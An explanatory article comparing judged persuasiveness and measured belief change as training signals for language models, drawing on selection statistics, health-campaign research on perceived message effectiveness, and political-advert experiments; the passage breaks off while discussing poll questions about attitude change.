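# Judged persuasiveness and measured belief change as training signals for AI

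## Two ways to score a persuasive message

Persuasion is the attempt to change what another person believes or does with a message. Researchers commonly score persuasive messages in two ways. They ask people how convincing a message is, or they check whether it changed readers' minds. The choice matters in artificial intelligence because language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can learn to produce more of whatever scores highly. A health agency that wants a model to write better anti-smoking adverts has to choose which score to train it on, and so does a safety researcher who wants to know how persuasive a model could become if someone used it to do harm.

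For *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Esin Durmus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic collected arguments of about 250 words, some by people and some by models, for 56 claims. One claim was that "emotional AI companions should be regulated". They measured only changes of opinion, so the scores in this example are invented. Suppose thirty people rate how convincing one argument for that claim is from 1 to 7, and the average is 5.6. Several thousand other readers state their agreement with the claim on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after reading the argument, and their average rises from 58 to 60. A second argument for the same claim averages only 4.9 with its raters but raises its readers' agreement by 4 points. Whether a model learns to write like the first argument or the second depends on which score its trainers use.

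### Rated persuasiveness

The 5.6 measures rated persuasiveness, which is a person's judgement of how convincing a message is, or of which of two messages is more convincing. Health researchers call it perceived message effectiveness and usually measure it on a scale. *Developing the Message Assessment Scale for Tobacco Prevention Campaigns* describes a six-item version in which viewers rate, on a five-point scale, how far they agree that an advert is, for instance, powerful, informative, convincing or worth remembering. A smoker could agree with all six items without intending to quit.

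Argument researchers often prefer to show raters two messages, ask which is more convincing, and build a ranking from many such choices. Raters no longer have to decide what a score of 5 means, though their tastes still differ a great deal. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), crowdworkers made pairwise judgements of 22 debaters. Their agreement was 0.188 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, but the overall ranking was highly stable. Averaging evidently removes much of the disagreement between raters but not the preferences most of them share, so a stable ranking may still reflect something other than the power to change minds.

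Some studies ask people to predict how a message will affect others. In *I understand your perspective* (2026), crowdworkers saw two counter-arguments to someone's stated opinion and picked the one they thought more likely to change that person's view. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, people forecast how news articles would affect climate skeptics, moderates and advocates, and researchers compared the forecasts with the articles' actual effects. A prediction of belief change is still an opinion about a message, not a measurement of its effect, so these answers belong with the ratings.

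*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the experimental literature, classes ratings as proxies and warns that a reader can call a message very persuasive without changing their stance at all.

### Measured belief change

Measured belief change is how much a message shifts people's stated agreement with a claim. The simplest way to measure it is to ask the same question before and after the message. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), participants rated their agreement with a proposition from 0 to 100, and a persuader then argued for the opposite side. The score is the later rating minus the earlier one, with the sign flipped when the persuader argued against the proposition, so a positive score always means movement toward the persuader's side. The researchers also repeated the question after every message, which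 shows when in the conversation a person's agreement changed.

People's answers can change for reasons unrelated to the argument. They may answer carelessly, or guess what the experimenter hopes to see and answer accordingly. To check for this, Anthropic's team showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their answers barely changed. That rules out a good deal of random noise, but people who wouldn't change their answer about a fact might still raise their rating by a point to please the experimenter on a question such as how to regulate AI companions, where any answer is defensible.

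A control group deals with most of these problems. Researchers randomly assign people to read the message or not, then compare the two groups' answers. One experiment in the survey on language-model persuasion did not need to ask people's views beforehand. Of the people who had read nothing, 24.4% agreed with the thesis of a propaganda article, compared with 43.5% of those who had read a version written by GPT-3. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, combined both methods. They asked everyone before and after, and measured the effect as the difference in later answers between people who had a persuasive conversation and people who did not, adjusted for each person's first answer.

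What the control group reads also affects the result. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), it read one sentence stating the topic, for example that the penny should stay in circulation. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors*, a set of experiments from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, used two different baselines. All four short messages raised people's intentions to follow public-health guidelines compared with no message, but none did so consistently compared with a standard public-health message. A trainer choosing between two drafts is also comparing one message with another, where the differences are small.

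### How a score trains a model

A training signal is the number or choice that determines which outputs a training method makes more likely. These methods depend on a language model answering partly at random, so that one prompt yields many replies with different scores.

Because people cannot score every reply a model might write, developers often train a reward model, a separate model that predicts the human score from the text. A reward model trained on convincingness ratings learns to predict those ratings, but Hackenburg and colleagues trained theirs on examples of belief change. The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection, in which the writing model produces n candidate replies and the user sees only the one the reward model scores highest. This method does not change the writing model. Hackenburg and colleagues chose among 12 candidates in one study and 20 in another.

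Supervised fine-tuning does change the writing model. Trainers collect messages that scored well and train the model further to imitate them. The score only determines which messages are selected, so the model also learns to copy features that had no part in their success. Preference optimization uses pairs of messages instead. Training makes the message with the better label more likely relative to the other, so the model also learns from the messages that did worse. Pairwise ratings can be used directly as labels. Belief change takes more work because someone has to measure the effect of both messages before labeling them.

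In reinforcement learning, a model repeatedly writes a reply, receives a score and adjusts. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes the same training procedure run with different rewards. One version included a judge's score for strategy, and another included a reward based on the listener's beliefs. Language models played both the judge and the listener. The trained model's replies depend on which features go along with a high score.

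### What selection does to a message

For best-of-n selection it is possible to calculate this. Call the signal S, and let f be any measurable feature of a message, such as its length or its true effect on belief. Assume that across the candidates f and S are jointly normal: each follows a bell curve, and the average value of f changes in a straight line as S rises. Each candidate's f then splits into a part that S predicts and a remainder unrelated to S. Choosing the candidate with the highest S means choosing an extreme value of the predictable part, while the remainder is a random draw that averages zero. Relative to an ordinary candidate, the winner's expected gain in f is therefore

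corr(f, S) × SD(f) × m_n

where corr(f, S) is the correlation between feature and signal, SD(f) is the feature's standard deviation (its typical spread among candidates), and m_n is the number of standard deviations by which the best of n draws from a bell curve exceeds the average. Pham (2020), in *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics*, states the general result and credits it to the statisticians David and Galambos. A table from the University of Washington puts m_n at 0.56 for two candidates, 1.63 for twelve and 1.87 for twenty. It reaches only 2.15 at thirty-nine, so extra candidates soon add little.

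Suppose, for illustration, that the candidate messages' true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point on the 0–100 agreement scale, and that ratings correlate 0.25 with true effect. By the formula, choosing the best-rated of twelve messages gains 0.25 × 1 × 1.63, or about 0.41 points of belief change, while choosing with a perfect signal would gain 1.63. Matching that gain with ratings this weak would take more than ten billion candidates, so adding candidates cannot close the gap in practice. A correlation of 0.25 is not wildly pessimistic, because under the same assumptions it means that the better-rated of two messages is also the more effective one 58% of the time, which is the success rate in a review of health-campaign messages.

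Now let f be length, and suppose it correlates 0.5 with ratings and 0.1 with belief change. Selecting by rating makes the winning message longer by 0.81 standard deviations, and selecting by true belief change makes it longer by 0.16. If the candidates average 200 words with a standard deviation of 40, the winners average about 233 words when selected by rating and 207 when selected by belief change. Length would increase even if it had no effect of its own and only accompanied some other quality that raters like.

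Training can repeat this selection. If developers fine-tune a model on the 233-word winners, generate new candidates with the same spread and select again, five rounds add more than 160 words under ratings and about 33 under belief change. Real correlations would probably change over those rounds, because raters who like 230 words may lose patience at 360. The formula's main weakness is that it assumes a correlation found among ordinary messages still holds among the unusual ones that heavy selection turns up. A property that raises the signal without raising what the signal was meant to measure is an exploitable feature, and the more training relies on such a property, the less reliable its original correlation becomes as a guide. Selection also has little effect under either signal if a model's twelve replies are nearly identical, a possibility Hackenburg and colleagues raise about heavily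 trained commercial models.

### What belief change costs

If belief change is what a trainer wants, the obvious course is to measure it. The trouble is the number of readers. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give the standard formula for comparing two averages:

n = 2 × σ² × (1.960 + 0.842)² / Δ²

Here n is the number of people in each group, σ is the standard deviation of individual answers and Δ is the difference the researcher wants to detect. The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference. Suppose one message moves readers by 1 point more than another, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points because some people move a lot, many do not move and a few move in the opposite direction. Then n is 2 × 400 × 7.85, or about 6,300 readers for each message.

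The number of readers needed depends only on the ratio of Δ to σ, as the formula in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* shows, and halving Δ quadruples that number. Neither assumed value looks too pessimistic. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* reports that differences between alternative forms of a message are small and vary widely from case to case. A pilot for *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found an average change of 0.91 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.43, or 36% of the scale's range. A standard deviation of 36 points on the 0–100 scale would raise the requirement to around 20,000 readers per message, although adjusting for what researchers already know about each person could cut that by about half.

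Ratings require far fewer participants. One person can rate a dozen messages in a sitting, whereas someone who has read one argument about the penny is no longer a fresh subject for another. Ratings also tend to spread messages further apart. If two messages differ by half a point on a seven-point scale and raters have a standard deviation of 1.5 (invented numbers again), the same formula gives about 140 raters per message. The pandemic experiments fit this pattern. In pre-tests where each participant rated many messages, several scored significantly higher for persuasiveness than the control message, but the later tests of intentions could not reliably distinguish the chosen ones from standard advice. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* describes a rapid protocol in which recruits rate random sets of candidate messages to rank a large pool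 before a campaign starts. Its designers meant it to complement slower tests of behaviour, which can cover only a few messages.

Telling two particular messages apart with confidence takes 6,300 readers, but training can tolerate a good deal of error in each score. If true effects have a standard deviation of 1 and individual changes have one of 20, the average shift among just 27 readers correlates about 0.25 with a message's true effect. The invented ratings have the same correlation, and choosing the best of twelve messages by either score gains 0.41 points. The two scores can still teach a model very different habits. The error in a small sample of readers is mostly random and doesn't favor long messages, so choosing by measured change raises the winner's length by only 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.81 under ratings.

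### Where the two signals disagree

We can split 100 messages at the midpoint twice, once by rating and once by true effect on belief. With a correlation of 0.25 and the same bell curves as before, the four resulting groups have the following sizes.

| | More effective half | Less effective half |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher-rated half** | 29 messages: both signals select them | 21 messages: only ratings select them |
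| **Lower-rated half** | 21 messages: only belief change selects them | 29 messages: neither signal selects them |

Training on ratings rewards every message in the top row, including 21 that people admire but that change beliefs comparatively little. Training on accurately measured belief change rewards every message in the left-hand column, including 21 that raters would have rejected.

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), a study in which people debated policy questions with a chatbot, gives some evidence of both kinds of disagreement. Among the 73 participants whose opinions changed, the chatbot's messages were most often followed by a shift in stance (83% of the time) when they prompted the person to think about real organisations or sources. But participants gave their highest ratings to replies that used personal stories, calling half of them persuasive. One participant rated such a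 reply persuasive, then defended their original view more firmly. The percentages don't show how common such cases are, because the sample is small and excludes everyone whose opinion didn't change, and the chatbot's strategies varied with the conversation rather than being assigned at random.

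## Health campaigns: do the messages people rate highest work best?

Health agencies were choosing messages by audience rating long before anyone trained a language model to persuade, so researchers have had years to compare the ratings with changes in attitude and behaviour. Agencies adopted the practice because they have to pick adverts before broadcasting them and can't wait to see which ones work. According to *Developing the Message Assessment Scale for Tobacco Prevention Campaigns*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention expects even a campaign with enough reach to need 12 to 18 months on air to change the attitudes it targets, and 18 to 24 months to change behaviour.

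Designers of health campaigns ask members of the target audience to rate drafts, then keep those with the highest average ratings. The US Food and Drug Administration has relied on ratings throughout The Real Cost, the campaign against teenage smoking and later vaping that it launched in 2014. Researchers have not agreed on a standard set of questions, and a review of tobacco campaigns alone found 126 different measures in 75 studies. Some questions measure message perceptions, which are what viewers think of the advert, for example whether it is convincing or grabs their attention. Others measure effects perceptions, which are what viewers think the advert does to them, for example how much it discourages them from vaping. Many studies have mixed the two or treated them as interchangeable.

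### The correlation of .41

Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, complained that researchers had "assumed rather than demonstrated" that ratings were valid. They pooled 40 correlations between people's ratings of a message and their attitudes, and found a correlation of .41 after correcting for attenuation, which is the weakening of a correlation by measurement error in the questionnaires. The correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two questionnaires' reliabilities. If both reliabilities were .85, for instance, an observed correlation of .35 would become .41.

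Dillard, Weber and Vail took the result as evidence that ratings are useful for developing campaigns. Later work mostly supported this. In six studies that followed viewers of anti-smoking messages over time, ratings correlated .26 with later intentions to quit and .20 with quitting behaviour. An exception is *Effects of Vaping Prevention Messages on Electronic Vapor Product Beliefs*, a randomized trial with young adults. Participants who gave the messages higher ratings did not differ in their intentions to vape from those who gave lower ratings, and the links between ratings and beliefs about harm were no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

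All these correlations compare people with one another. A campaign designer has to compare messages.

### The better-rated message wins 58% of the time

In 2018, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe compared 151 pairs of messages from 35 studies that had both ratings and measured effects. The better-rated message was also the more effective one in 58% of the pairs. Jongenelis, Drane and colleagues (2023) cite this result alongside the .41 in *Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale*, and note that it did not differ statistically from chance.

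The two figures are on different scales, but a success rate can be converted into a correlation. Suppose that messages' average ratings and average effects are jointly normal with correlation r, as in the selection formula earlier. The differences between two randomly drawn messages then have the same correlation. After rescaling, these differences form a round cloud of points in which rating and effect are two directions, separated by an angle whose cosine is r. The better-rated message is the less effective one only in two opposite wedges of the cloud, each as wide as that angle, so this happens with probability arccos(r)/π. The chance p that the better-rated message is also the more effective one is therefore

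p = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

If p is 0.58, r is about 0.25, the value used in the earlier examples. This message-level correlation describes how closely the ranking of messages by average rating matches their ranking by average effect.

With 151 pairs, the usual margin of error on this figure is about 8 percentage points either way, so the correlation could be anywhere from near 0 to 0.48. The real uncertainty is larger because pairs from the same study are not independent.

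Measurement error lowers the estimated correlation between ratings and effects. With the spreads assumed earlier (1 point for messages' true effects and 20 for individual changes), an experiment with 400 readers per message has a standard error of 1 point for each effect, as large as the spread in true effects. Effects measured this way correlate only 0.71 with the true ones, so a measured correlation of 0.25 would correspond to a true one of 0.35. Ratings would then pick the message with the larger true effect about 61% of the time.

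The choice of pairs could bias the figure in either direction, because O'Keefe had to use whatever comparisons researchers had published. It is easier to pick the better message from ratings when an experimenter compares a polished advert with a dull one than when the two messages are rewordings of the same advice. The averaging method also matters. O'Keefe also calculated a rank correlation within each study, and the mean across the 35 studies was −.053, practically zero. A study of four messages can supply six pairs but only one rank correlation, so studies with many messages count for more in the 58%. Compared with the study-by-study average, 0.25 seems too high.

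Ratings did better when they clearly favoured one message. Among pairs with a large or statistically significant rating gap, the better-rated message was more effective in 64% to 67% of cases, significantly better than chance. An improvement like this would be expected even if ratings were no more valid at the extremes. With a constant correlation of 0.25, the formula's assumptions predict a success rate of about 63% in the half of pairs with the wider gaps and 53% in the other half, so a designer can put some trust in a wide gap but almost none in a narrow one.

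### Why ratings can sort people but not messages

Ratings correlate .41 with attitudes but pick the better message only slightly more often than chance. O'Keefe later argued that these two findings are compatible. The .41 is a person-level correlation, which measures how closely each person's rating of a message matches their later attitude. It can be strongly positive even when ratings put the messages in exactly the wrong order.

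The numbers below are invented to illustrate this. Three smokers read message A and three others read message B. Each smoker rates the message from 1 to 7 and rates from 0 to 100 how much they agree that they should quit this year.

| Reader | Agreement before | Rating of A | Agreement after A | Rating of B | Agreement after B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed smoker | 38 | 3 | 40 | 2 | 44 |
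| Undecided smoker | 58 | 5 | 60 | 4 | 64 |
| Smoker planning to quit | 78 | 7 | 80 | 6 | 84 |
| **Average** | **58** | **5** | **60** | **4** | **64** |

Across the six readers, the correlation between rating and later agreement is .91, even though A has the higher average rating and B moved its readers three times as far. The correlation depends on the sum, across readers, of each reader's distance from the overall average rating times their distance from the overall average agreement. That sum is 154. Differences among people who read the same message contribute 160, and the difference between the messages contributes −6, which pulls the correlation in the opposite direction. The messages barely affect the correlation because the readers differ from one another so much more than the messages do.

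Ratings of health messages can depend more on the person rating than on the message. When 1,692 American adults rated six short warnings about chemicals in cigarette smoke, a single factor common to all six warnings accounted for more than 81% of the variation in their answers, and each warning's own factor accounted for 1.5%. Some people rated every warning highly, and others were unimpressed by all of them. The warnings were very similar, so differences between messages would probably have affected ratings more in a more varied set of adverts.

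O'Keefe suggested that people who give high ratings may simply be more ready to change. A smoker who has already set a date for quitting may find an anti-smoking advert convincing, while a committed smoker finds it stupid. Six months later the first smoker is more likely to have quit, even if the advert influenced neither of them. Several findings fit this account. Smokers who had tried to quit before rated anti-smoking messages higher than other smokers did, and people who had received the HPV vaccine were more favourable to messages promoting it.

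This removes most of the evidence offered for ratings, but it doesn't show that ratings are wrong. If the same smokers rate every draft, those who are about to quit will raise all the scores together, and the comparison between drafts may still be accurate. Only data on messages can settle whether it is. It is easy to mistake evidence about people for evidence about messages, and O'Keefe quoted a passage from his own 2018 review as a particularly clear example of this mistake.

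### The replies

Joseph Cappella, another communication researcher, replied to O'Keefe in 2018, defending ratings as a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness. He had already helped produce some of the better evidence for that view. In *Efficiently and Effectively Evaluating Public Service Announcements*, Bigsby, Cappella and Seitz (2013) showed each of 1,139 smokers four anti-smoking adverts, chosen at random from a set of 100, and then asked about their intentions to quit. They scored each advert by its average rating across viewers rather than by each smoker's own rating. Smokers who had seen better-rated adverts reported stronger intentions to quit. A smoker's own readiness to quit has little influence on an average over dozens of viewers, so it can't easily explain the result.

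O'Keefe objected that the study cannot isolate the effect of any single advert, because everyone saw four. He is right, but the random selection of adverts weakens the objection. If better-rated adverts were no more effective than others, the smokers who happened to see them should have been no keener to quit. The study therefore does provide evidence about whether better-rated messages are more effective, although it measured intention rather than behaviour. Its result is also compatible with O'Keefe's own figures, since a sample of that size could detect a fairly weak relationship.

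Researchers have also tested whether people change their attitude because a message impresses them, or are impressed because they already agree with it. For *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* (2007), Dillard, Shen and Vail fitted statistical models of each causal direction to four datasets and ran an experiment with two public service announcements. All five studies favoured the view that ratings influence attitudes rather than the reverse. Surveys of 1,128 teenagers during The Real Cost campaign gave more mixed results. Over five rounds about eight months apart, teenagers whose ratings rose tended to hold stronger beliefs about the harms of smoking in the next round, but stronger beliefs also led to higher ratings later.

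Both results concern the direction of cause within a person, so they don't show which of two drafts a designer should broadcast. Even if being impressed by an advert does change people's minds, a less impressive advert might change more minds in another way, such as by giving people a fact they didn't know.

*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) cites a randomized trial by Ma and colleagues as evidence against the critics of ratings. Ma and colleagues recruited 1,514 American teenagers who were open to vaping and split them into three groups. One group watched adverts from the Real Cost campaign about damage to health, another watched the campaign's adverts about addiction, and a control group watched videos of plain text while a narrator read neutral information, such as how manufacturers make vaping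 devices. The teenagers watched and rated their three videos in three weekly sessions, then answered questions about their openness to vaping in a fourth.

The campaign adverts scored higher than the control videos on both effects perceptions (an average of 3.89 against 2.91 on a five-point scale) and message perceptions (4.28 against 4.03). The teenagers who saw the adverts also ended the trial less open to vaping (2.18 against 2.36 on a four-point scale). Early ratings predicted each teenager's openness to vaping weeks later. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, effects perceptions accounted for the adverts' entire influence.

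The prediction compares people, not messages, so O'Keefe's objection applies. The mediation analysis starts from a randomized difference between groups, but its second step relies on the same person-level link. The group averages do compare messages, but these are professional adverts and a narrated text about manufacturing, which differ so much that designers would rarely need a rating scale to choose between them.

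Comparing the two sets of campaign adverts comes closer to a real choice between messages. The health adverts earned higher ratings than the addiction adverts (3.99 against 3.80 for effects perceptions) and left teenagers slightly less open to vaping (2.16 against 2.21). But the difference in openness to vaping is only 0.05 standard deviations and could easily be chance. By the earlier sample-size formula, confirming it would take about 6,300 teenagers per group, and the trial had about 500. Ma and colleagues acknowledged that they could not test individual messages, so Carrella and colleagues claim more than the trial can support.

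In three experiments, Carrella and colleagues found that people judged political adverts that matched their personality to be more persuasive than adverts that did not, and that a pop-up warning about targeting made no meaningful difference to these judgements. Their scale included statements such as "Overall, I like this ad". The experiments don't show whether the adverts changed anyone's political views, or whether the warning would have limited the change.

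### Asking about the advert or about oneself

If ratings are used, it may help to ask people how a message affects them rather than what they think of the message. Jongenelis and colleagues showed each of 3,001 Australian drinkers one of three pieces of advice, such as keeping count of their drinks. Three weeks later, 1,749 of them reported how often they had followed it. The researchers adjusted for how often people had already been doing so. Drinkers who rated the advice's effect on them one standard deviation higher then scored .17 standard deviations higher on later behaviour, compared with .07 for ratings of the message itself. When both ratings were in the analysis, ratings of the message no longer detectably predicted behaviour. Some of the gap probably reflects poor measurement, because the message score came from only two questions, whose answers did not agree closely.

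One of those two questions was whether the advice was easy to understand. It received the highest average of any item, 4.26 out of 5. People who agreed more strongly that the advice was easy to understand were more likely to say they would follow it, but three weeks later they were not detectably more likely to report having done so. This is weak evidence that ratings favour fluency. Clear wording may well be necessary for persuasion, but once nearly everyone understands a message, making it even easier to read might raise its rating without changing what people do.

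Studies of smoking and vaping show a similar pattern. In the trial by Ma and colleagues, effects perceptions were about twice as strongly associated with openness to vaping as message perceptions were. In *Message perceptions and effects perceptions as proxies for behavioral impact*, Gottfredson, Noar and colleagues (2021) found that effects perceptions, but not message perceptions, helped explain the influence of anti-smoking messages on stubbing out cigarettes early, skipping them and trying to quit.

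These findings are again mostly about people, which gives questions about oneself a built-in advantage. A teenager who says an advert strongly discourages them from vaping, and then says they probably won't vape next year, has answered nearly the same question twice. The two types of rating also overlap a great deal. Their correlation was .84 among 999 adults who used both to rate warnings about cigarette chemicals.

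In the vaping trial, ratings of the campaign adverts and control videos differed by 0.89 standard deviations on effects perceptions (the personal questions), but by only 0.34 on message perceptions. That is a reason to prefer the personal questions, though it remains uncertain whether they are any better for ranking two competent adverts.

### Asking about other people

Rating questions often don't specify whom the message should persuade, and some are explicitly about other people. In *Exploring the Interplay Between Message Format, Need for Cognition and Personal Relevance*, a trial of messages about physical activity, readers said whether inactive people their own age would become more active after reading the material and whether it would help them convince friends and family.

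For *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2008), Dillard and Ye studied 155 students and 100 community members to find out whom raters have in mind when they judge a message. Most thought of more than one person or group, and their choices varied with both the message and the rater. The more people or groups they considered, the higher their ratings.

Two adverts can receive different ratings because they make raters think of different audiences. An advert that mentions parents, students and office workers might be rated higher even if it persuades none of them any better. If so, a model trained on the ratings could learn to address many groups at once to raise its ratings. Questions that specify the reader and the behaviour should reduce the problem. Jongenelis and colleagues asked about readers' own beliefs and drinking partly to make the measurement more precise.

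### Current practice and an alternative

Despite this debate, studies from 2025 and 2026 still use ratings to choose messages, often without measuring whether the choice was right. *Perceived impact of mass media campaign messages on smoking and mental health* (2026) justifies the familiar six-item scale partly by its ability to predict later attempts to quit. O'Keefe considers this kind of person-level evidence irrelevant to choosing messages.

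In *Developing Tobacco Risk Communications for Young Adults Susceptible to Dual Use* (2026), the three candidate warnings rated highest for smoking averaged 4.06, 4.00 and 3.99. Each average had a margin of error of almost a quarter of a point, so much of their order may be due to chance. The order was also different for vaping, where the third of these warnings scored slightly higher than the other two.

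*Perceived effectiveness of messages to address cervical cancer screening barriers* (2025) found the same pattern as the vaping trial. Average ratings for the message themes ranged from 3.25 to 3.44, compared with 2.45 for a control message, so every theme beat the control by at least four times the largest gap between themes. With 1,536 people, the ratings were precise enough to separate some themes, but precise ratings don't show which theme would bring more women to screening.

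Researchers now use the same scales for AI-generated adverts. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements* (2025), participants rated such adverts on five items, two about the advert's effect on them and three about the advert itself. A developer who used the combined score as a training signal would give more weight to whether an advert is attention-grabbing, useful and convincing than to whether it discourages anyone from vaping.

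Designers who want better evidence can randomly assign people to drafts and measure their attitudes or intentions afterwards. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* examines whether this ranks messages the same way as measuring behaviour. Across 317 studies of 22 kinds of message variation, the relative effectiveness of messages was "strikingly similar" whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Ratings have largely lacked this kind of message-level support. The finding applies to attitudes toward what a message recommends, which designers can't measure by asking people whether they liked the advert.

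## Political messages: forecasts, self-reports and experiments

Political campaigns choose messages much as health agencies do, by asking people they trust which draft will work. Political scientists are better able to check those choices, because they can measure the effects of hundreds of messages on randomly assigned survey participants. They can therefore compare messages with one another, which was not possible in most of the health research.

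In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested 172 messages that campaigners had used on 21 issues. One, from the Marijuana Policy Project, cited a Gallup poll in which 66% of Americans supported legal marijuana for adults (Yale University, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade*, 2024). The researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people either to read messages on three issues or to read nothing, then asked everyone's opinion on the issues. Each message's effect was the difference in opinion between those who read it and those who read nothing.

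Two other groups then predicted those effects. The first was 1,524 practitioners from campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations, 91% of whom said they were directly involved in developing messages. They made 22,763 predictions, or about 15 each. The second was 21,247 members of the public, who made about three predictions each.

Practitioners and members of the public both did barely better than chance. Highly experienced practitioners and those who called themselves experts on an issue did no better than the rest. Members of the public overestimated how much messages would persuade people, and once Broockman and colleagues adjusted for this, practitioners had no meaningful advantage over them.

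A training signal can get the sizes of effects wrong if it ranks the messages correctly, because best-of-n selection uses only the ranking. A forecaster who doubles every effect, for example, still puts the messages in the right order. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 people forecast the effects of seven messages about masks. Academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, and every group overestimated the effects, but the forecasts correlated with the results. A forecast can also be accurate about sizes but useless for choosing between messages. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, found that 640 behavioural scientists predicted experiments no better than simple rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect". That rule gives every message the same score, so a trainer could not use it to pick one.

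### Whether averaging forecasts helps

The near-chance result concerns individual predictions, and the average of many people's predictions can be much more accurate. In *Predicting experimental results*, 208 academics forecast how 15 different incentives would affect people's effort at a task. The average of their forecasts correlated 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasters. In *Policy choice and the wisdom of crowds*, 65% of individual experts correctly identified the better of two policies, but the average forecast of 30 experts was right 86% of the time.

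How much averaging helps depends on how far forecasters agree. Suppose each person's forecasts correlate r with the true effects, and any two people's forecasts correlate ρ with each other. Averaging k people keeps what their forecasts have in common and shrinks the rest, so the correlation between the average forecast and the truth is

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

Success rates of 65% and 86% correspond to correlations of about 0.45 and 0.91 under the conversion used for the health-campaign pairs. With k at 30, these correlations imply a ρ of about 0.23, so the policy experts agreed with one another only weakly, and averaging removed most of their separate errors.

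Political practitioners apparently agree very little too. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford reports from an interview with Broockman that practitioners' predictions were not consistent with one another, and infers that the profession lacks even a mistaken conventional wisdom. When predictions disagree more, averaging them also removes more of the error. Suppose one practitioner picks the better message 52% of the time (an r of about 0.06). If ρ, the correlation between practitioners' predictions, is 0.05, the average of 30 practitioners would be right 57% of the time and that of an unlimited crowd 59%. If ρ is 0.2, even an unlimited crowd would reach only 54% or 55%. A campaign that polled its whole staff might therefore do a little better than one that trusted its chief strategist, but it could not expect to get close to 86%.

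### How little there is to predict

Messages for the same candidate usually don't have very different effects, whereas policies as different as psychotherapy and a leaflet can. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analysed an archive of 617 video adverts that mostly Democratic campaigns tested through the company Swayable in 2018 and 2020, with more than 500,000 participants. The archive included every experiment of this type that Swayable ran, so campaigns could not hide disappointing results. Participants watched an advert or an unrelated public service video and then said how likely they were to vote for the candidate.

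Measured effects vary partly because different people happen to watch each advert. The researchers estimated how much variation this would produce and removed it, leaving the spread of the true effects. Effects below are in points on a 0–100 scale.

| Elections | Participants per advert | Average effect | Standard deviation of true effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 479 | 2.27 | 1.42 |
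| 2020, below presidential level | 348 | 1.18 | 0.47 |
| 2020, presidential | 717 | 0.85 | 0.34 |

It is common for one advert to be 50% more effective than average, but the absolute differences are tiny, which limits how well any judge can tell which advert is better. A judge whose guess about each advert's effect was typically off by 1 point would be impressive. That judge would pick the better of two adverts about 80% of the time among the 2018 adverts, but only 60% of the time among the 2020 presidential adverts.

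The experiments also have errors. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points after adjustment for things like party, the estimated effect of a presidential advert shown to 717 people has a standard error of 0.93 points, nearly three times the spread of the true effects. Someone who knew every true effect would then rank only 61% of pairs of adverts in the same order as the experiments.

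Broockman and colleagues had fewer than 400 readers per message in the 172-message study, so noise of this kind probably made the forecasters look worse than they were. Under the spreads assumed for health adverts (1 point for true effects and 20 for individuals), a perfect forecaster would pick the message with the larger measured effect 75% of the time, and a forecaster whose predictions correlated 0.25 with the true effects would do so 56% of the time. The practitioners were far from perfect, but "barely better than chance" is consistent with weak skill, about as much as O'Keefe's 58% implies for ratings.

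Two presidential adverts typically differ by 0.38 points, and by the earlier sample-size formula a campaign would need about 67,000 viewers per advert to detect that difference. Campaigns can still benefit from much smaller tests. If a campaign tested twelve such adverts on 717 viewers each and ran the one that performed best, the selection formula gives an expected gain of 0.19 points, or 22% more than an average advert achieves. At the $2.50 per participant that Hewitt and colleagues assume, those viewers would cost about $21,500. Choosing among the same adverts with a forecaster who is right 52% of the time would gain about 4%. In Hewitt and colleagues' simulations, a typical Senate campaign did best by spending 10% to 13% of its media budget on experiments.

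Hewitt and colleagues also had research assistants code the adverts for features that academics or campaigners thought important. Two of these bear on the suspicion about confidence and polish. Adverts with high production values were not consistently more effective. Pushy adverts, which told viewers aggressively and explicitly what to do or think, were better at making viewers like the candidate in both sets of 2020 elections, but not at winning votes. This was the only one of 39 such tests in which a feature predicted an outcome consistently across elections. It is also weak evidence, because the assistants often disagreed about which adverts were pushy and nobody had varied pushiness at random. *What's at stake in political messaging?* (Hewitt, 2022), which drew on experiments that also covered policy issues, similarly found that no theory it tested could reliably separate strong messages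 from weak ones.

### Asking people whether a message changed their mind

Asking readers how a message affected them seems safer than having forecasters guess how strangers will react, and pollsters often ask such questions. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, found nearly 200 of them in American polls from 2017 and 2018. One poll asked 575 Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the Senate candidate Roy Moore made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% said more likely.

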